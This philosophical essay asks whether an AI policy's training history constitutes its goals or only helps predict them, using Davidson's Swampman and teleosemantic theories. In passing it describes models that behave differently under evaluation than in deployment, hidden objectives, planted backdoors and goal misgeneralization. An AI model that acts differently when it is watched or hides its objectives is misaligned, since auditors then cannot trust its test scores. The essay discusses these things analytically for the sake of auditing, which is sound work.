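# Whether a policy's training history helps predict its goals even if it does not constitute them

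## Policies, goals and the Swampman story

An AI system's training history is everything that produced it, including the data, the rewards, the order of the training stages, the random seed (the number that initialises the random parts of the process) and the people who ran it. Auditors, who judge how a system will behave once people rely on it, often infer its goals from that history. Philosophers of mind have long disputed whether a creature's past is part of what makes its thoughts and aims what they are. Someone can deny that it is and still think the past is a good guide to behaviour. Knowing where someone went to school helps in guessing whether they speak French, even though speaking French is entirely a matter of what they can do now. The claim that history helps predict goals is easy to confuse with the claim that it partly constitutes them, and a well-known thought experiment about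 a man created by lightning makes them easier to confuse.

### Policies and weights

A policy is a mapping from observations to actions. For noughts and crosses it could be a table with a move beside every board position. For a language model the observation is the text so far and the action is the next word, which is why Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, uses "model" and "policy" interchangeably. Strictly, the network's output is a probability for every word in its vocabulary, 32,000 of them in Patel's running example. A program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. (Real systems work with tokens, which are often fragments of words, but nothing here turns on that.)

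The weights are the numbers that, together with the architecture, determine what the network computes on every input. The architecture specifies how many layers the network has and which operation each layer carries out. Two networks with the same architecture and weights compute the same policy. They may still give different replies to the same prompt, because the program picks words partly at random, but any given reply has the same probability for both.

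Having the same weights is a stronger condition than having the same behaviour, because systems that behave identically can work differently inside. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that any finite function a system can compute by processing representations could also be computed by an enormous look-up table that stores an output for each input. Someone who saw only the inputs and outputs could not tell the two systems apart.

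### What training does, and what it leaves open

Training a language model usually begins with random weights and changes them in small steps. Suppose one of the training texts is "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". The network receives the first four words and assigns its 32,000 probabilities to the possible fifth. The trainer then computes a loss, a number that is high when the network gave little probability to the words that actually came next:

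loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

Here T is the number of words in the text, and each p is the probability the network assigned to the word in that position after receiving the words before it. If the network assigned every word in the vocabulary the same probability, "jumps" would add 10.37 to the loss. A probability of one half for "jumps" would add 0.69, and a probability of one would add nothing. For each weight, a procedure called gradient descent calculates whether a small increase or decrease would lower the average loss over the training texts, then moves the weight slightly in that direction. The trainer repeats this a very large number of times.

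*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training to natural selection, with low loss in place of survival. It also notes that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves the weights towards lower loss. Despite this difference, training is the closest thing a network has to an ancestry, and philosophical arguments about the origins of minds apply to networks largely through this analogy.

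A network with only this much training continues text. It may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions occur in the data. Developers therefore add later stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they run the same procedure on a smaller and better set of texts, such as questions followed by good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people first compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. The reward model then stands in for human reviewers, as *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains, and its scores guide further changes to the first network. In the simplest version that Patel derives, the trainer multiplies the loss on each answer by that answer's reward, so high-scoring answers become more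 probable and answers with a negative score become less probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes recent gains in capability increasingly to post-training techniques like these and to extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more initial training.

The training distribution is the range of inputs a network receives in training and how often each kind occurs. Inputs unlike those are off-distribution. The loss depends only on the training inputs, but the trained weights determine an output for every possible input, including ones that resemble nothing in the data. Patel remarks that no training set could contain all possible questions. A vocabulary of 32,000 words allows about 3.5 × 10⁴⁰ strings of nine words, and although most are gibberish, there are still far more sensible ones than any dataset could hold.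 Many different settings of the weights can do equally well on the training data but give different outputs on other inputs.

Patel gives an invented example, which he calls hyperbolic, of a reward model whose training pairs contain only high-quality answers, so that the preferred answer differs from the other mostly in formatting. The reward model could learn to score formatting alone. Nobody would notice this on the training pairs, because a reward model that also scored substance would rank them in much the same way. But it might also give a high score to neatly formatted nonsense, and a language model trained against such scores would drift towards producing it. The example does not come from an experiment, but the gap it illustrates between scoring on the training pairs and scoring elsewhere follows from the loss being a sum over training examples only.

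### What a goal is, and why an auditor asks

A woman catches the number 12 bus at eight o'clock every weekday. A neighbour could say that her goal is to catch the number 12 or that it is to get to her office, and on an ordinary morning both descriptions predict the same behaviour. If the bus company cancels the route and she walks, borrows a bicycle or asks a colleague for a lift, her goal was to get to the office. If she instead looks up where else she could ride a number 12, that suggests her goal was to catch that bus.

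In the dispositional sense, a policy's goal is an outcome that it acts to bring about across many settings, including settings it did not encounter in training. A policy can have such a goal without feeling or wanting anything. This definition does not refer to the policy's past, unlike the etiological view, on which a goal depends on the history of selection or learning behind it.

Textbooks on reinforcement learning often use "goal" for something else, the total reward that the learning procedure is designed to maximise. Developers set that reward as part of the training problem, but the trained policy may pursue something that was only correlated with high reward in the training data. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization when the policy pursues it competently. The policy may also behave too inconsistently for the word "goal" to apply at all.

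Test scores are useful and much easier to check than claims about goals, so an auditor could report only scores. But a score summarises behaviour on the test's inputs, and general-purpose systems now write text, produce images and operate computers in response to requests that no tester foresaw. Someone who knows that the woman is going to the office can make a decent forecast of what she will do when there is snow on the roads or a strike, even without having watched her on such a morning. The neighbour can't make that forecast from a list of the mornings she caught the bus without also having some view about why she caught it.

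Another problem with scores is that some models can tell evaluation from deployment and behave differently in each, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, AAP's press release for the safety report. A good score for such a model may show only how it behaves when its input looks like a test. An auditor who has only the score cannot tell whether the model behaves well everywhere. A correct account of the model's goals would settle this, but it is harder to obtain because it covers cases the auditor has not seen.

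### A man from a swamp and a network from nowhere

The American philosopher Donald Davidson told the Swampman story in 1987. Davidson is standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. His body breaks down into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, moves just as Davidson did. It walks out of the swamp, moves into his house, and seems to recognise his friends, return their greetings in English and write philosophy articles. Nobody can tell the difference, but Davidson insists that there is one. Swampman cannot recognise his friends, because it has never met them. It utters the sound "house", but it did not learn that sound in surroundings that would give it a meaning. Davidson concludes that the replica means nothing by the sounds it makes and has no thoughts. In a footnote, he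 allows that an accidental or artificial creature could think, and says that Swampman only needs time to acquire the right causal history.

Davidson was working on a different problem, how people can know their own thoughts with special authority if what they think depends partly on things outside them. In *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, Richmond (2025) lists earlier versions of the story by Christopher Boorse in 1976 and Ruth Millikan in 1984, and defends its usefulness against philosophers who think Millikan disposed of it long ago.

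In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply the Swampman story to AI and ask whether the content of internal states requires the right origin or can also arise from learning, design and the role a state plays within a system. Language models did not evolve, so a theory that bases content on evolutionary history alone will have difficulty accounting for them. They do have a training history, though, so a closer parallel to Swampman would be a model without one.

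Suppose a trained policy has a billion weights, each a 16-bit number, and a second network with the same architecture has every bit of its weights set by a coin toss. The chance that the two sets of weights match exactly is one in a number about 4.8 billion digits long, so such a network is no more likely to turn up than Swampman is. If they did match, the second network would be an untrained duplicate, meaning a policy with the same weights as a trained one, but whose weights did not come from training. It would continue "The quick brown fox" with the same probabilities as the trained policy, decline the same requests and make the same mistakes on off-distribution inputs, because the weights and architecture determine what a network computes, and both are identical here.

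Whether the duplicate has the trained policy's goals is a different question from whether the trained policy's history helps predict what the duplicate will do. The first is about what having a goal consists in, and the second is about evidence. Somebody who sides with Davidson might reason that the duplicate has no past and therefore no goals, which leaves nothing to base a forecast on. The opposite conclusion about goals can lead to a similar mistake, since somebody who finds Davidson's verdict absurd might reason that the history can never have been much use because the duplicate has all the goals without it. Both draw a conclusion about evidence from a claim about what goals are, without giving a reason why one follows from the other.

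In the dispositional sense, the duplicate has the same goals as its twin, because it acts to bring about the same outcomes in the same settings. A philosopher who takes history to be part of a goal will deny that the duplicate has these goals, but can still agree with someone using the dispositional sense about what the duplicate will output.

The trained policy's history can still help predict how the duplicate will behave. Suppose that every refund request in the training data came with an order number, and that an auditor who knows this suspects the trained policy will handle requests without one badly. If that suspicion is reasonable, it is equally reasonable about the duplicate, provided the auditor knows the weights are the same, even though the duplicate has never received a refund request. It is harder to say how useful the suspicion is to someone who can also study the weights, and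 that depends on how much they can work out from them.

### Histories and records

The auditor in the refund example knows the training history. Actual auditors have only a training record, which is what somebody has told or shown them about the history, such as a list of datasets, a set of logs or a developer's word. A record can be partial, missing or false. A developer may describe the fine-tuning data accurately but leave out a final round of reinforcement learning, through carelessness or on purpose, and someone who downloads a file of weights from the internet may get no description at all. Editing the record doesn't change the history or the policy, but it can change what a sensible auditor expects of the policy.

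For the untrained duplicate, a false training record supports better forecasts than a true one. An auditor who is given the trained policy's record will have an entirely false account of where the duplicate came from, but will forecast its behavior as well as the trained policy's. An auditor who is given only a true record, which reports that a billion weights were settled by coin tosses, will expect gibberish and get fluent English. The false record is more useful only because, by an absurd coincidence, the coin tosses produced the same weights as training did. With an ordinary model, no such coincidence makes up for errors in the record, and an auditor whose record omits a stage of training may miss whatever that stage did to the weights.

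## Constituting a goal and being evidence of one

Davidson compared having a thought to having a sunburn. Two people can have skin in exactly the same condition, one from an afternoon on the beach and the other from too long under a lamp, and only the first is sunburned. A doctor who examined them without knowing how they had spent the week could not tell which one had the sunburn, but she could still predict that both would peel.

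Drought is related to tree rings in a different way. A ring that grew in a year when caterpillars stripped the leaves can be as narrow as one that grew in a dry year, so drought is not part of what it means for a ring to be narrow. But narrow rings and dry years occur together often enough for each to be evidence of the other. Researchers infer past droughts from the rings, and a forester with a rainfall record can expect a narrow ring for the driest year before anyone cuts down the tree.

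### The two roles

A policy's training history could be part of what makes a goal the goal it is, just as being caused by the sun is part of what makes a burn a sunburn. It could also be evidence of the policy's goals, just as a drought is evidence that a tree grew a narrow ring that year. Training history could matter in both of these ways or in neither.

A policy's training history helps constitute a goal if the policy would lack that goal without that history, whatever its present structure. The condition about present structure is needed because everybody agrees that training causes a policy to have the weights it has. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a bank whose neural network, SmartCredit, scores mortgage applicants. The bank makes a causal claim when it tells a rejected applicant that, with a different training set, the same starting program could have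 ended up judging people's political affiliation or their favourite films. Someone who gives history a constitutive role also claims that the history would make a difference even with the weights held fixed, so that a trained policy could have a goal that its untrained duplicate lacks.

History plays an evidential role if learning about it rationally changes an auditor's forecast of behaviour. Let B be some behaviour, H a fact about the training history and K everything the auditor already knows. Then H plays an evidential role for that auditor when

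P(B | H, K) ≠ P(B | K)

Because evidence depends on background knowledge K, the same fact can be evidence for one auditor and useless to another. A doctor who has examined the burn learns nothing more about whether it will peel from hearing that the patient was at the beach, but a colleague on the telephone who has not seen the patient learns a good deal. A fact's constitutive role does not depend on what anyone knows, so if the sun is part of what makes a burn a sunburn, that is true for both doctors.

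Someone could therefore accept either role without the other. A philosopher who thinks that a goal requires a learning history, and who would also want to see the training data before approving a model, accepts both. Ruth Millikan is in this group, since on her account things of one kind resemble each other because of a common history, which is also why people can generalise about them. Another philosopher might agree with her about goals, and so accept the constitutive role, but reject the evidential one. This philosopher might think that gradient descent is too erratic for the training data to help predict the result, or might have in mind an auditor who knows so much about the weights that the data add nothing.

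AI researchers often treat a model's training history as evidence of its goals without treating it as part of what constitutes them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues define a model's objective by its behaviour, but they also gave some of their auditors its training data to search for clues. A person could reject both roles by defining goals by behaviour and imagining an auditor who can calculate the model's output for any input, and so doesn't need its history. Someone who rejects Davidson's verdict on Swampman and infers that history is useless as evidence also rejects both roles.

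### Goals that depend on a history of selection

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function. Philosophers of biology usually explain this by saying that animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood. Teleosemantics, which Millikan developed and David Papineau and Karen Neander elaborated, extends this idea from organs to mental content. Suppose a pattern of activity in the brains of ancestral frogs helped them survive because it occurred when flies were about. The same pattern in a living frog then has the function of carrying information about flies, and therefore represents flies. The theory requires only that the mechanism producing the frog's states has the right kind of selection history. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) stresses that nobody needs to have interpreted those states beforehand.

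The theory is attractive in large part because it allows for mistakes. Landau and Keren illustrate the difficulty of accounting for mistakes with Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a state in an animal's brain occurs when it sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and the animal is never wrong. Selection offers a way to separate the two cases. If ancestors with this state survived because it helped them respond to dogs, then it is an error when the state occurs in response to a horse. Goals raise a similar problem, because a policy that has a goal should be able to fail at it, and a description of everything the policy does may not show which of those things are failures.

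Cappelen and Dever apply such ideas to the meaning of AI outputs. They start from the idea that SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of the system's causal history, and they propose a "teleofunctionalist hypothesis" about predication, which is applying a description such as "high risk" to a particular person. Butlin (2022) discusses goals directly in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*.

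Butlin contrasts two neural networks, AlexNet and DQN. AlexNet, from 2012, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. Its trainers supplied the correct label after each picture, and its answer had no effect on which picture came next. DQN learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. Its moves changed what appeared on the screen next, and its only feedback was the change in the score, so to do well it had to learn moves that earned nothing at once but led to positions where more points were available. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value. On his account, a system has goals only if its outputs result from a learning process that is sensitive in this way, one that uses information about how outputs affect later inputs and tends to increase reward over a whole episode. DQN meets this condition, unlike AlexNet.

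The account applies to policies that have stopped learning, because their outputs still result from the earlier learning. But suppose engineers record what DQN does in each situation and train a new network on the recordings with the method used for AlexNet. The copy might play just as well, but Butlin says it is not an agent and has no goals, because its own training was never sensitive to instrumental value. He says the same of Swampman at the moment it appears. The copy is the more useful example for an auditor, since developers often train one model to imitate another.

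An auditor who rejects Butlin's theory should still want to know that a network is a copy. The recordings cover only some situations, and the copy may differ from the original in others, so an auditor who knows how it was made has a reason to test it there. Butlin uses the same history to deny that the copy has goals, but he and the auditor can still agree about what it will do. He says that his sense of "goal" marks a difference between kinds of norm, and that he is not describing what it is for an animal to behave in a goal-directed way.

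Anyone who derives a language model's goals from its history also has to decide which part of the history counts. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* points out that initial training on text rewards the statistically likely next word, whether or not the resulting text is true. Fine-tuning on human feedback tends to penalise answers for being false or incoherent, so the two stages suggest different answers to what the model's task is. Butlin holds that models with only the first kind of training are not agents, because their outputs do not affect their inputs during training. An assistant later trained by reinforcement learning to complete long tasks would seem to satisfy his condition, at least for whatever the later training shaped.

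### Goals that depend on present behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the intentional stance, in which we predict what something will do by assuming that it has certain beliefs and desires and will do what is sensible given them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts this as a working account of belief, in which a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. The paper finds this account hard to apply to language models, because their apparent beliefs change easily with the context and they readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it.

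Beliefs and desires also have to be attributed together. A man's walking to the kitchen is evidence that he wants tea only if he believes the kettle is there. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reports that many philosophers who identify beliefs and desires with dispositions accept this, and places them close to Dennett for that reason. An auditor inferring a policy's goal from its behaviour must therefore assume something about what information the policy is using. If that assumption is wrong, a policy with a bad goal can look merely ill-informed.

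Marks and colleagues define an objective as something a model pursues consistently across many settings, including settings it did not meet in training. This is close to the dispositional sense of a goal. A model can have several objectives, even conflicting ones. It need not represent an objective internally, and the objective need not be the one its developer trained it for. Their example is a model that does whatever it believes reward models favour. If it reads in a prompt that reward models have some newly discovered preference, it will start to satisfy that preference, while a model that merely repeats the behaviours reward models favoured during training will not.

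The words "did not meet in training" refer to the past, so read literally, they could make whether a policy has the objective depend on its training history. Suppose a policy is helpful in every setting it met in training and useless in all others. It fails the definition. An untrained duplicate that behaves identically might pass, because every setting is new to it. It seems better to read the phrase as requiring broad dispositions. New settings are a good test of these because a policy can do well in familiar settings for narrow reasons, and a policy with narrow dispositions lacks the objective whether or not anyone trained it.

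The definition in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) is harder to place. It counts a system as an agent if the system would change its policy in response to a change in what its actions bring about. The paper's example is a mouse that starts in the middle of an icy strip of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. If the experimenters change the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has noticed the change goes left.

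If the experimenters moved the cheese, a trained policy with fixed weights would generally keep going right, but retraining would produce a policy that went left. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process counts as an agent and that the finished policy, in general, does not. They say the same about thermostats. An existing thermostat will not adapt if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

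This resembles the etiological view, but the definition depends on what the creation process would have produced in a different world, and an auditor can ask that about any system whose creation process can be described. It still distinguishes a trained policy from its untrained duplicate. Training would have responded if the cheese had been moved, and coin tosses would not, so the duplicate doesn't qualify as an agent even when the auditor counts the coin tosses as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues also disagree with Butlin, who holds that policies that no longer learn are still agents. A language model complicates both positions, because it may go left when its prompt tells it that the cheese has moved, without any change to its weights. By the definition in *Discovering Agents*, it would then seem to be an agent in its own right, at least with respect to changes that somebody describes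 to it.

### Goals that depend on use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, starts from the fact that AI systems are artefacts. (Metasemantics is the study of what gives words or states their meaning.) A system has what the abstract calls a deployment function if people design, deploy or use it for some purpose. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training rewarded only predicting the next word.

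Engineers do not know what most parts of a neural network do, so it is not obvious how their intentions could give those parts a function. The abstract's answer draws on the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans wanted concrete that would survive the sea but did not know about the plates. According to the argument, the minerals still had the function of forming plates, because that is how they contributed to what the Romans wanted. In the same way, a part of a network has a function if it contributes to the purpose people have for the whole, and it malfunctions if it does not. This account allows for error, which is what attracted people to etiological theories, without appealing to training.

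The abstract is about what internal states represent, but its idea of a system-level function extends naturally to goals. If a company used the untrained duplicate on its help desk, it would give the duplicate the same function as the trained policy working there. If the company then had the duplicate write advertisements instead, its function would change without any change to its weights.

Part of the case for deployment functions is that researchers who study the insides of models have "largely ahistorical" concerns. They want to predict failures and correct bad behaviour in the tasks people now use the models for. That may be a good reason to choose a particular notion of function, but not to ignore training. According to the abstract, the roles that training stabilised may diverge from those people now want a model to fill, and such a divergence is an obvious place to expect a failure.

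### A forecast without a theory of goals

These accounts differ on the copy of DQN, the untrained duplicate and the thermostat, but they need not differ on whether a training history helps forecast behaviour. The argument that it does has four premises.

1. The architecture and weights settle the probability of every output on every input.
2. Different training histories tend to produce policies that behave differently.
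3. The auditor does not yet know how this policy behaves on the inputs that concern her.
4. What she learns about the history makes some of the possibilities more likely than others, in a way that affects the behaviour she wants to forecast.

It follows that learning about the history changes her forecast. Premise 1 is about computation, and it holds for the duplicate as well as the trained policy. Premise 2 is the causal claim that the bank makes to its rejected applicant, and both Butlin and Dennett could accept it. Premise 3 describes the auditor. It could be false of an auditor with unlimited time and computing power, whatever her opinion of Swampman. Premise 4 depends on the training run and what she learned about it, and is probably false if she learned only that the run began on a Tuesday.

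A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows that no definition of a goal enters the reasoning. Consider again the policy that handles refunds. The auditor thinks that when a customer gives no order number it may either ask for one or make one up. If it is the asking sort, she puts the chance of a wrong refund at 5 per cent, and if it is the inventing sort, at 60 per cent. At first she thinks the two equally likely. Then she learns that every request in the training data came with an order number, so the policy never had an occasion to learn to ask, and she raises the probability of the inventing sort to 0.8. Her forecast is a weighted average over the possibilities, where each k is one way the policy might behave:

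P(B | H) = Σ P(B | k) × P(k | H)

Before she learned about the data, the chance of a wrong refund was 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.325. Afterwards it was 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.49. Auditors can get the same answer whether they think the policy's goal depends on its past or on its dispositions.

An etiologist might object that the behaviour itself depends on history. Butlin counts an output as an action only if it results from the right kind of learning, and Davidson denies that Swampman greets anybody, though it makes the sounds of a greeting. If B is "the policy greets the customer", the two auditors may disagree about whether B has happened even when they have the same transcript. They can avoid this by choosing a B that either of them could check without deciding whether the policy performed an action in Butlin's sense, such as the word "hello" appearing in the reply or a payment leaving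 the customer's account. Such a description is available for most of what worries an auditor.

Another objection is that a forecaster needs a theory of goals because goals are what make unfamiliar behaviour predictable. She does need hypotheses about patterns in behaviour, and often the most useful is that a policy brings about a certain outcome in many different circumstances. A dispositionalist and an etiologist who accept this hypothesis will expect the same outputs, whatever they call the pattern. The dispositionalist calls it a goal, while an etiologist considering the untrained duplicate may prefer to call it a replica of a goal, much as Neander says that Swampman can have only replica-beliefs and replica-desires.

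### Functions that nothing performs

Even if a policy's training history makes its goal what it is, identifying the goal from that history doesn't necessarily give the etiologist an advantage in predicting what the policy will do. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, imagines having a heart attack just as a physical duplicate of him appears in a swamp. Both clutch their chests. According to the etiological theorists whose argument he is explaining, Lalor's heart counts as malfunctioning because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping blood, but nothing is wrong with the duplicate's because it isn't supposed to do anything.

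A paramedic would give both of them the same prognosis. The function of Lalor's heart is to pump, but anyone who predicted from this that it would pump normally would be wrong. Functions are usually a fair guide to what organs do, since organs that rarely worked would seldom have survived selection. But a function can persist even when success is extremely rare. For example, the function of sperm cells is to fertilise eggs, and nearly all of them fail.

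Policies can be like this too. In one experiment, researchers trained a policy to play a game in which it earned reward by reaching a coin, which always lay against the wall at the far end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the policy ran past it to the wall. An etiologist may say that the policy's goal is the coin, because reaching it earned the reward, and that the policy fails to achieve its goal. This is coherent, just as it is coherent to say that a failing heart has the function of pumping. But a forecaster who reasoned from that goal would have expected the policy to stop at the coin. In the dispositional sense, the policy's goal is the wall, or something very like it.

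The same history would have been more useful to her as evidence. The coin and the wall were always together, so going for either earned the same reward. Someone who noticed this would have had reason to doubt that the policy would follow the coin to a new place. She might not have been confident that it would go for the wall either, but she would have known what to test. An etiologist asking which goal the history confers looks for the feature that explains the reward, while a forecaster also has to consider everything that accompanied that feature.

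On some etiological views, a system can even acquire content without any change in its behaviour. Lalor thinks Swampman gets meaningful states very quickly. When Swampman first appears and raises a hand to shoo away a fly, nothing in it is about flies. A moment later, it has followed the fly with its eyes, and feedback from the encounter has given it a reason to keep the structures that control the movement. Lalor holds that those structures are now about the fly, although the hand moves just as Lalor's own would have, both before and after. Nicholas Shea, whose account Landau and Keren favour, also denies that Swampman has settled content at the start but allows it to acquire some through interaction and learning. An observer could not tell from a film of Swampman when it acquired content, and would not need to know this to predict where its hand would go next.

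### Verdicts that refer to the past

Auditors describe what is wrong with a model as well as forecasting its behavior, and some of the terms they use imply a particular history, as "sunburn" does. A goal can have misgeneralized only if the policy was trained for some purpose. The untrained duplicate of the coin-and-wall policy would also run past the coin to the wall, but its goal has not misgeneralized, because it never matched anything in training.

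A backdoor is behaviour that somebody planted so that it appears only on a particular trigger input. If a trained policy has a backdoor, its duplicate strictly speaking has none, because nobody planted anything in it, but the trigger produces the same output from both. Because the trained policy's backdoor was planted, somebody is to blame for it, and the auditor has a reason to check other models that the same people had access to.

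Some words of this kind do not refer to the past. Marks and colleagues call an objective hidden if the model has it and generally does not disclose it when asked. This depends on what the model does, so the duplicate of a model with a hidden objective has one too. "Undesired" depends on what people want, and "malfunctioning", in the deployment-function proposal's sense, depends on what they are using the model for.

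Test scores can have the same historical fault. Auditors call a score contaminated when the test questions were in the training data, because the model may then answer them from memory and do worse on fresh questions of the same difficulty. An untrained duplicate of such a model would do just as well on the test and just as badly on the fresh questions, but its test score would not be contaminated, because it had never seen the test questions.

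## What the Swampman debate says about prediction

Philosophers have mostly debated whether Swampman thinks. Ruth Millikan denies that it does, and she also argues that no science of humans in general covers it. But she holds that someone who knows Swampman matches Davidson can infer a good deal about it from him, even though the two share no history. By the same reasoning, someone who knows that an untrained policy duplicates a trained one can infer a good deal about it from the trained one.

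### Why one frog is a guide to others

A student learns about frogs in general by dissecting one frog, and about sulphur by experimenting on one lump of it. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), Millikan calls groups like these real kinds. Many sorts of inferences from some members of a real kind to others are fairly reliable, and there is a reason they are.

Samples of a chemical substance are alike because they have the same inner structure. Humans have no such common structure, since almost every human gene exists in several versions. They are alike because of their shared history. Their genes are copies of their ancestors' genes, selection keeps removing harmful mutations, and each gene has to work alongside whichever others it is combined with.

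David Hull, a philosopher of biology, argued that a species is a historical individual, so no law of nature can be about one, and that there is no such thing as human nature. Millikan replies that psychology doesn't need strict laws, only generalisations that hold for good reason. She even counts 1969 Plymouth Valiants as a rough real kind. Policies that one developer trained on the same data with the same code would presumably qualify too.

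Membership of a real kind supports some inferences and not others. Examining one bullfrog won't let you infer how many spots the next one has. Other humans are a guide to Davidson's reflexes but not to his sex, language or talents. Swampman is a much better guide, because at the moment of its creation it and Davidson share an identical inner structure and form a real kind of their own, probably with no other members. Somebody who examined Swampman could infer that Davidson speaks French with an accent and can be persuaded to play the piano.

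### From humans to Davidson to Swampman

Davidson therefore belongs to two real kinds, and Millikan considers an argument that passes through both:

1. Because humans generally have a salivation reflex, Davidson probably has one.
2. Because Davidson has a salivation reflex, Swampman probably has one.
3. So, because humans generally have a salivation reflex, Swampman probably has one.

She accepts that the argument is sound but denies that it brings humans and Swampman under one empirical science. She thinks "because" is causal in the two premises and merely logical in the conclusion. ("Causal" is imprecise for the second premise, since nothing in Davidson causes Swampman to salivate. The same structure has the same effect in both.) Common descent connects Davidson with other humans, and sameness of structure connects him with Swampman, but no single connection holds between humans in general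 and Swampman.

A science covering both humans and swamp people would need a reason to expect the next swamp person to resemble the last, and Millikan thinks there is none. One could imagine changing a swamp person molecule by molecule into another swamp person, an elephant or the Eiffel Tower, without any step that marks the boundary of a kind. We can use facts about humans to make inferences about Swampman only because somebody knows that he matches a particular man. Those facts would not help us predict anything about an object that had formed by chance in a swamp and that nobody had compared with a person.

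Chains of probable inferences can also fail. A penguin is a bird, and a bird can probably fly, but a penguin can't. The salivation argument avoids this problem because its second step has no such exceptions. Swampman's body would do whatever Davidson's would do in the same conditions, however unusual a human Davidson may be.

Some facts about the original man are not true of Swampman, which has no parents, birthplace or native language. Millikan adds that Swampman is neither tall nor short, because those words compare someone with a biological group and Swampman has none. But Swampman and the original man would measure the same height with a tape measure.

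Another of Millikan's arguments is a greater threat to the dispositional sense of a goal. If Swampman is said to think about Davidson's wife because it is disposed to recognise her, Millikan asks under what conditions it would do so. It would fail to recognise her in a good enough disguise, and it would greet a lookalike from Australia if they ever met. She argues that nothing about Swampman's present state can determine which of these possible encounters count as normal. Davidson's past can at least begin to, since he acquired his concepts in particular circumstances. The dispositional sense of a goal refers to "many settings", and one could similarly ask which settings those are.

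An auditor making a forecast can choose the relevant settings herself. If she wants to know how a policy will treat a company's customers, the relevant settings are the ones those customers will create. The list is the same for a trained policy and its duplicate, and the two will behave alike in every setting on it. Choosing settings this way wouldn't satisfy Millikan, who asks what fixes the reference of a thought.

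### A car, a glass of water and a bicycle

Defenders of the etiological view have often tried to make Davidson's verdict on Swampman easier to accept. Ryder, in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, describes an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske in which a whirlwind assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of Dretske's Toyota Tercel. Dretske expects people to agree that this Twin-Tercel's fuel gauge does not represent the fuel level, because indicating the fuel level is not its function. He then invites them to judge Swampman the same way.

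Even someone who agrees with Dretske would be sensible to check the Twin-Tercel's fuel gauge before a long drive, because the needle falls as the tank empties, just as it does in Dretske's car. If Dretske's mechanic had noted that the needle in Dretske's car sticks at a quarter full, the Twin-Tercel's driver would want to know that too, even though the mechanic had never touched her car.

Ryder makes a related point about Swampman's successes. Davidson finds his way around his house because his brain contains something like an accurate model of it, and the model is accurate because the house shaped it over the years he lived there. Swampman has an equally accurate structure in its head, which explains its success too, but the house did not shape that structure. An observer could use either Davidson's model or the history that shaped it to predict where Swampman will look for the light switch.

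David Papineau defends teleosemantics differently in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), where he compares the theory with the discovery that water is H₂O. Chemists need not worry that we can imagine a clear, tasteless, drinkable liquid with a different chemical composition. In the same way, he argues, teleosemantics is about what beliefs and desires are in the actual world, so a merely imaginary creature cannot refute it, although many real swamp people would. Peters rejects this defence in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* (2014) and offers a version of the objection that relies only on real organisms.

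Papineau concedes that classifying beliefs by their history does not identify any property that makes them do anything, but he thinks knowing their history can help us predict their effects. He imagines someone using an old bicycle as a spinning wheel. If she already knew everything the machine could do, she would learn nothing more about its powers from hearing that it was designed as a bicycle. But if she knew only that it was of some use for spinning, its origin could help her understand the quirks that make it worse at the job than a proper spinning wheel. Papineau thinks our knowledge of psychological states is similarly incomplete.

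This account explains well why history is useful evidence, and it would apply to many policies whose developers have put them to new uses. It gives weaker support to the view that history partly constitutes a belief. If a whirlwind had assembled an exact copy of the bicycle, the copy would have the same quirks. Someone who knew that it matched the original bicycle would understand those quirks equally well by thinking about bicycle design, even though nobody had designed the copy for any purpose.

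In a later paper, *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, Papineau (2022) relies on a different argument. The philosopher Peter Schulte had objected that the molecular structure of water explains how water behaves, whereas a history of selection does not explain how a brain state behaves now. Papineau replies that the essence of a kind has to explain why certain properties occur together in its members, but need not explain how each member works. Copies of *Moby Dick*, for example, share thousands of words because they all derive from one original. Swallows, bats and dragonflies all have acute senses and can swoop because selection separately shaped each of them to catch insects in the air. He thinks representation is like this second case, so its essence is a history of selection and Swampman would not represent anything.

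Papineau describes a good reason to generalise from one case to another, whether or not he is right about essences. A reader who has seen a misprint in one copy of a novel can expect it in other copies of the same edition. The printing history justifies that expectation, though the ink on each page is enough to explain what the page looks like. A reader who already knew that two books matched letter for letter would not need the printing history.

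### Two laboratories

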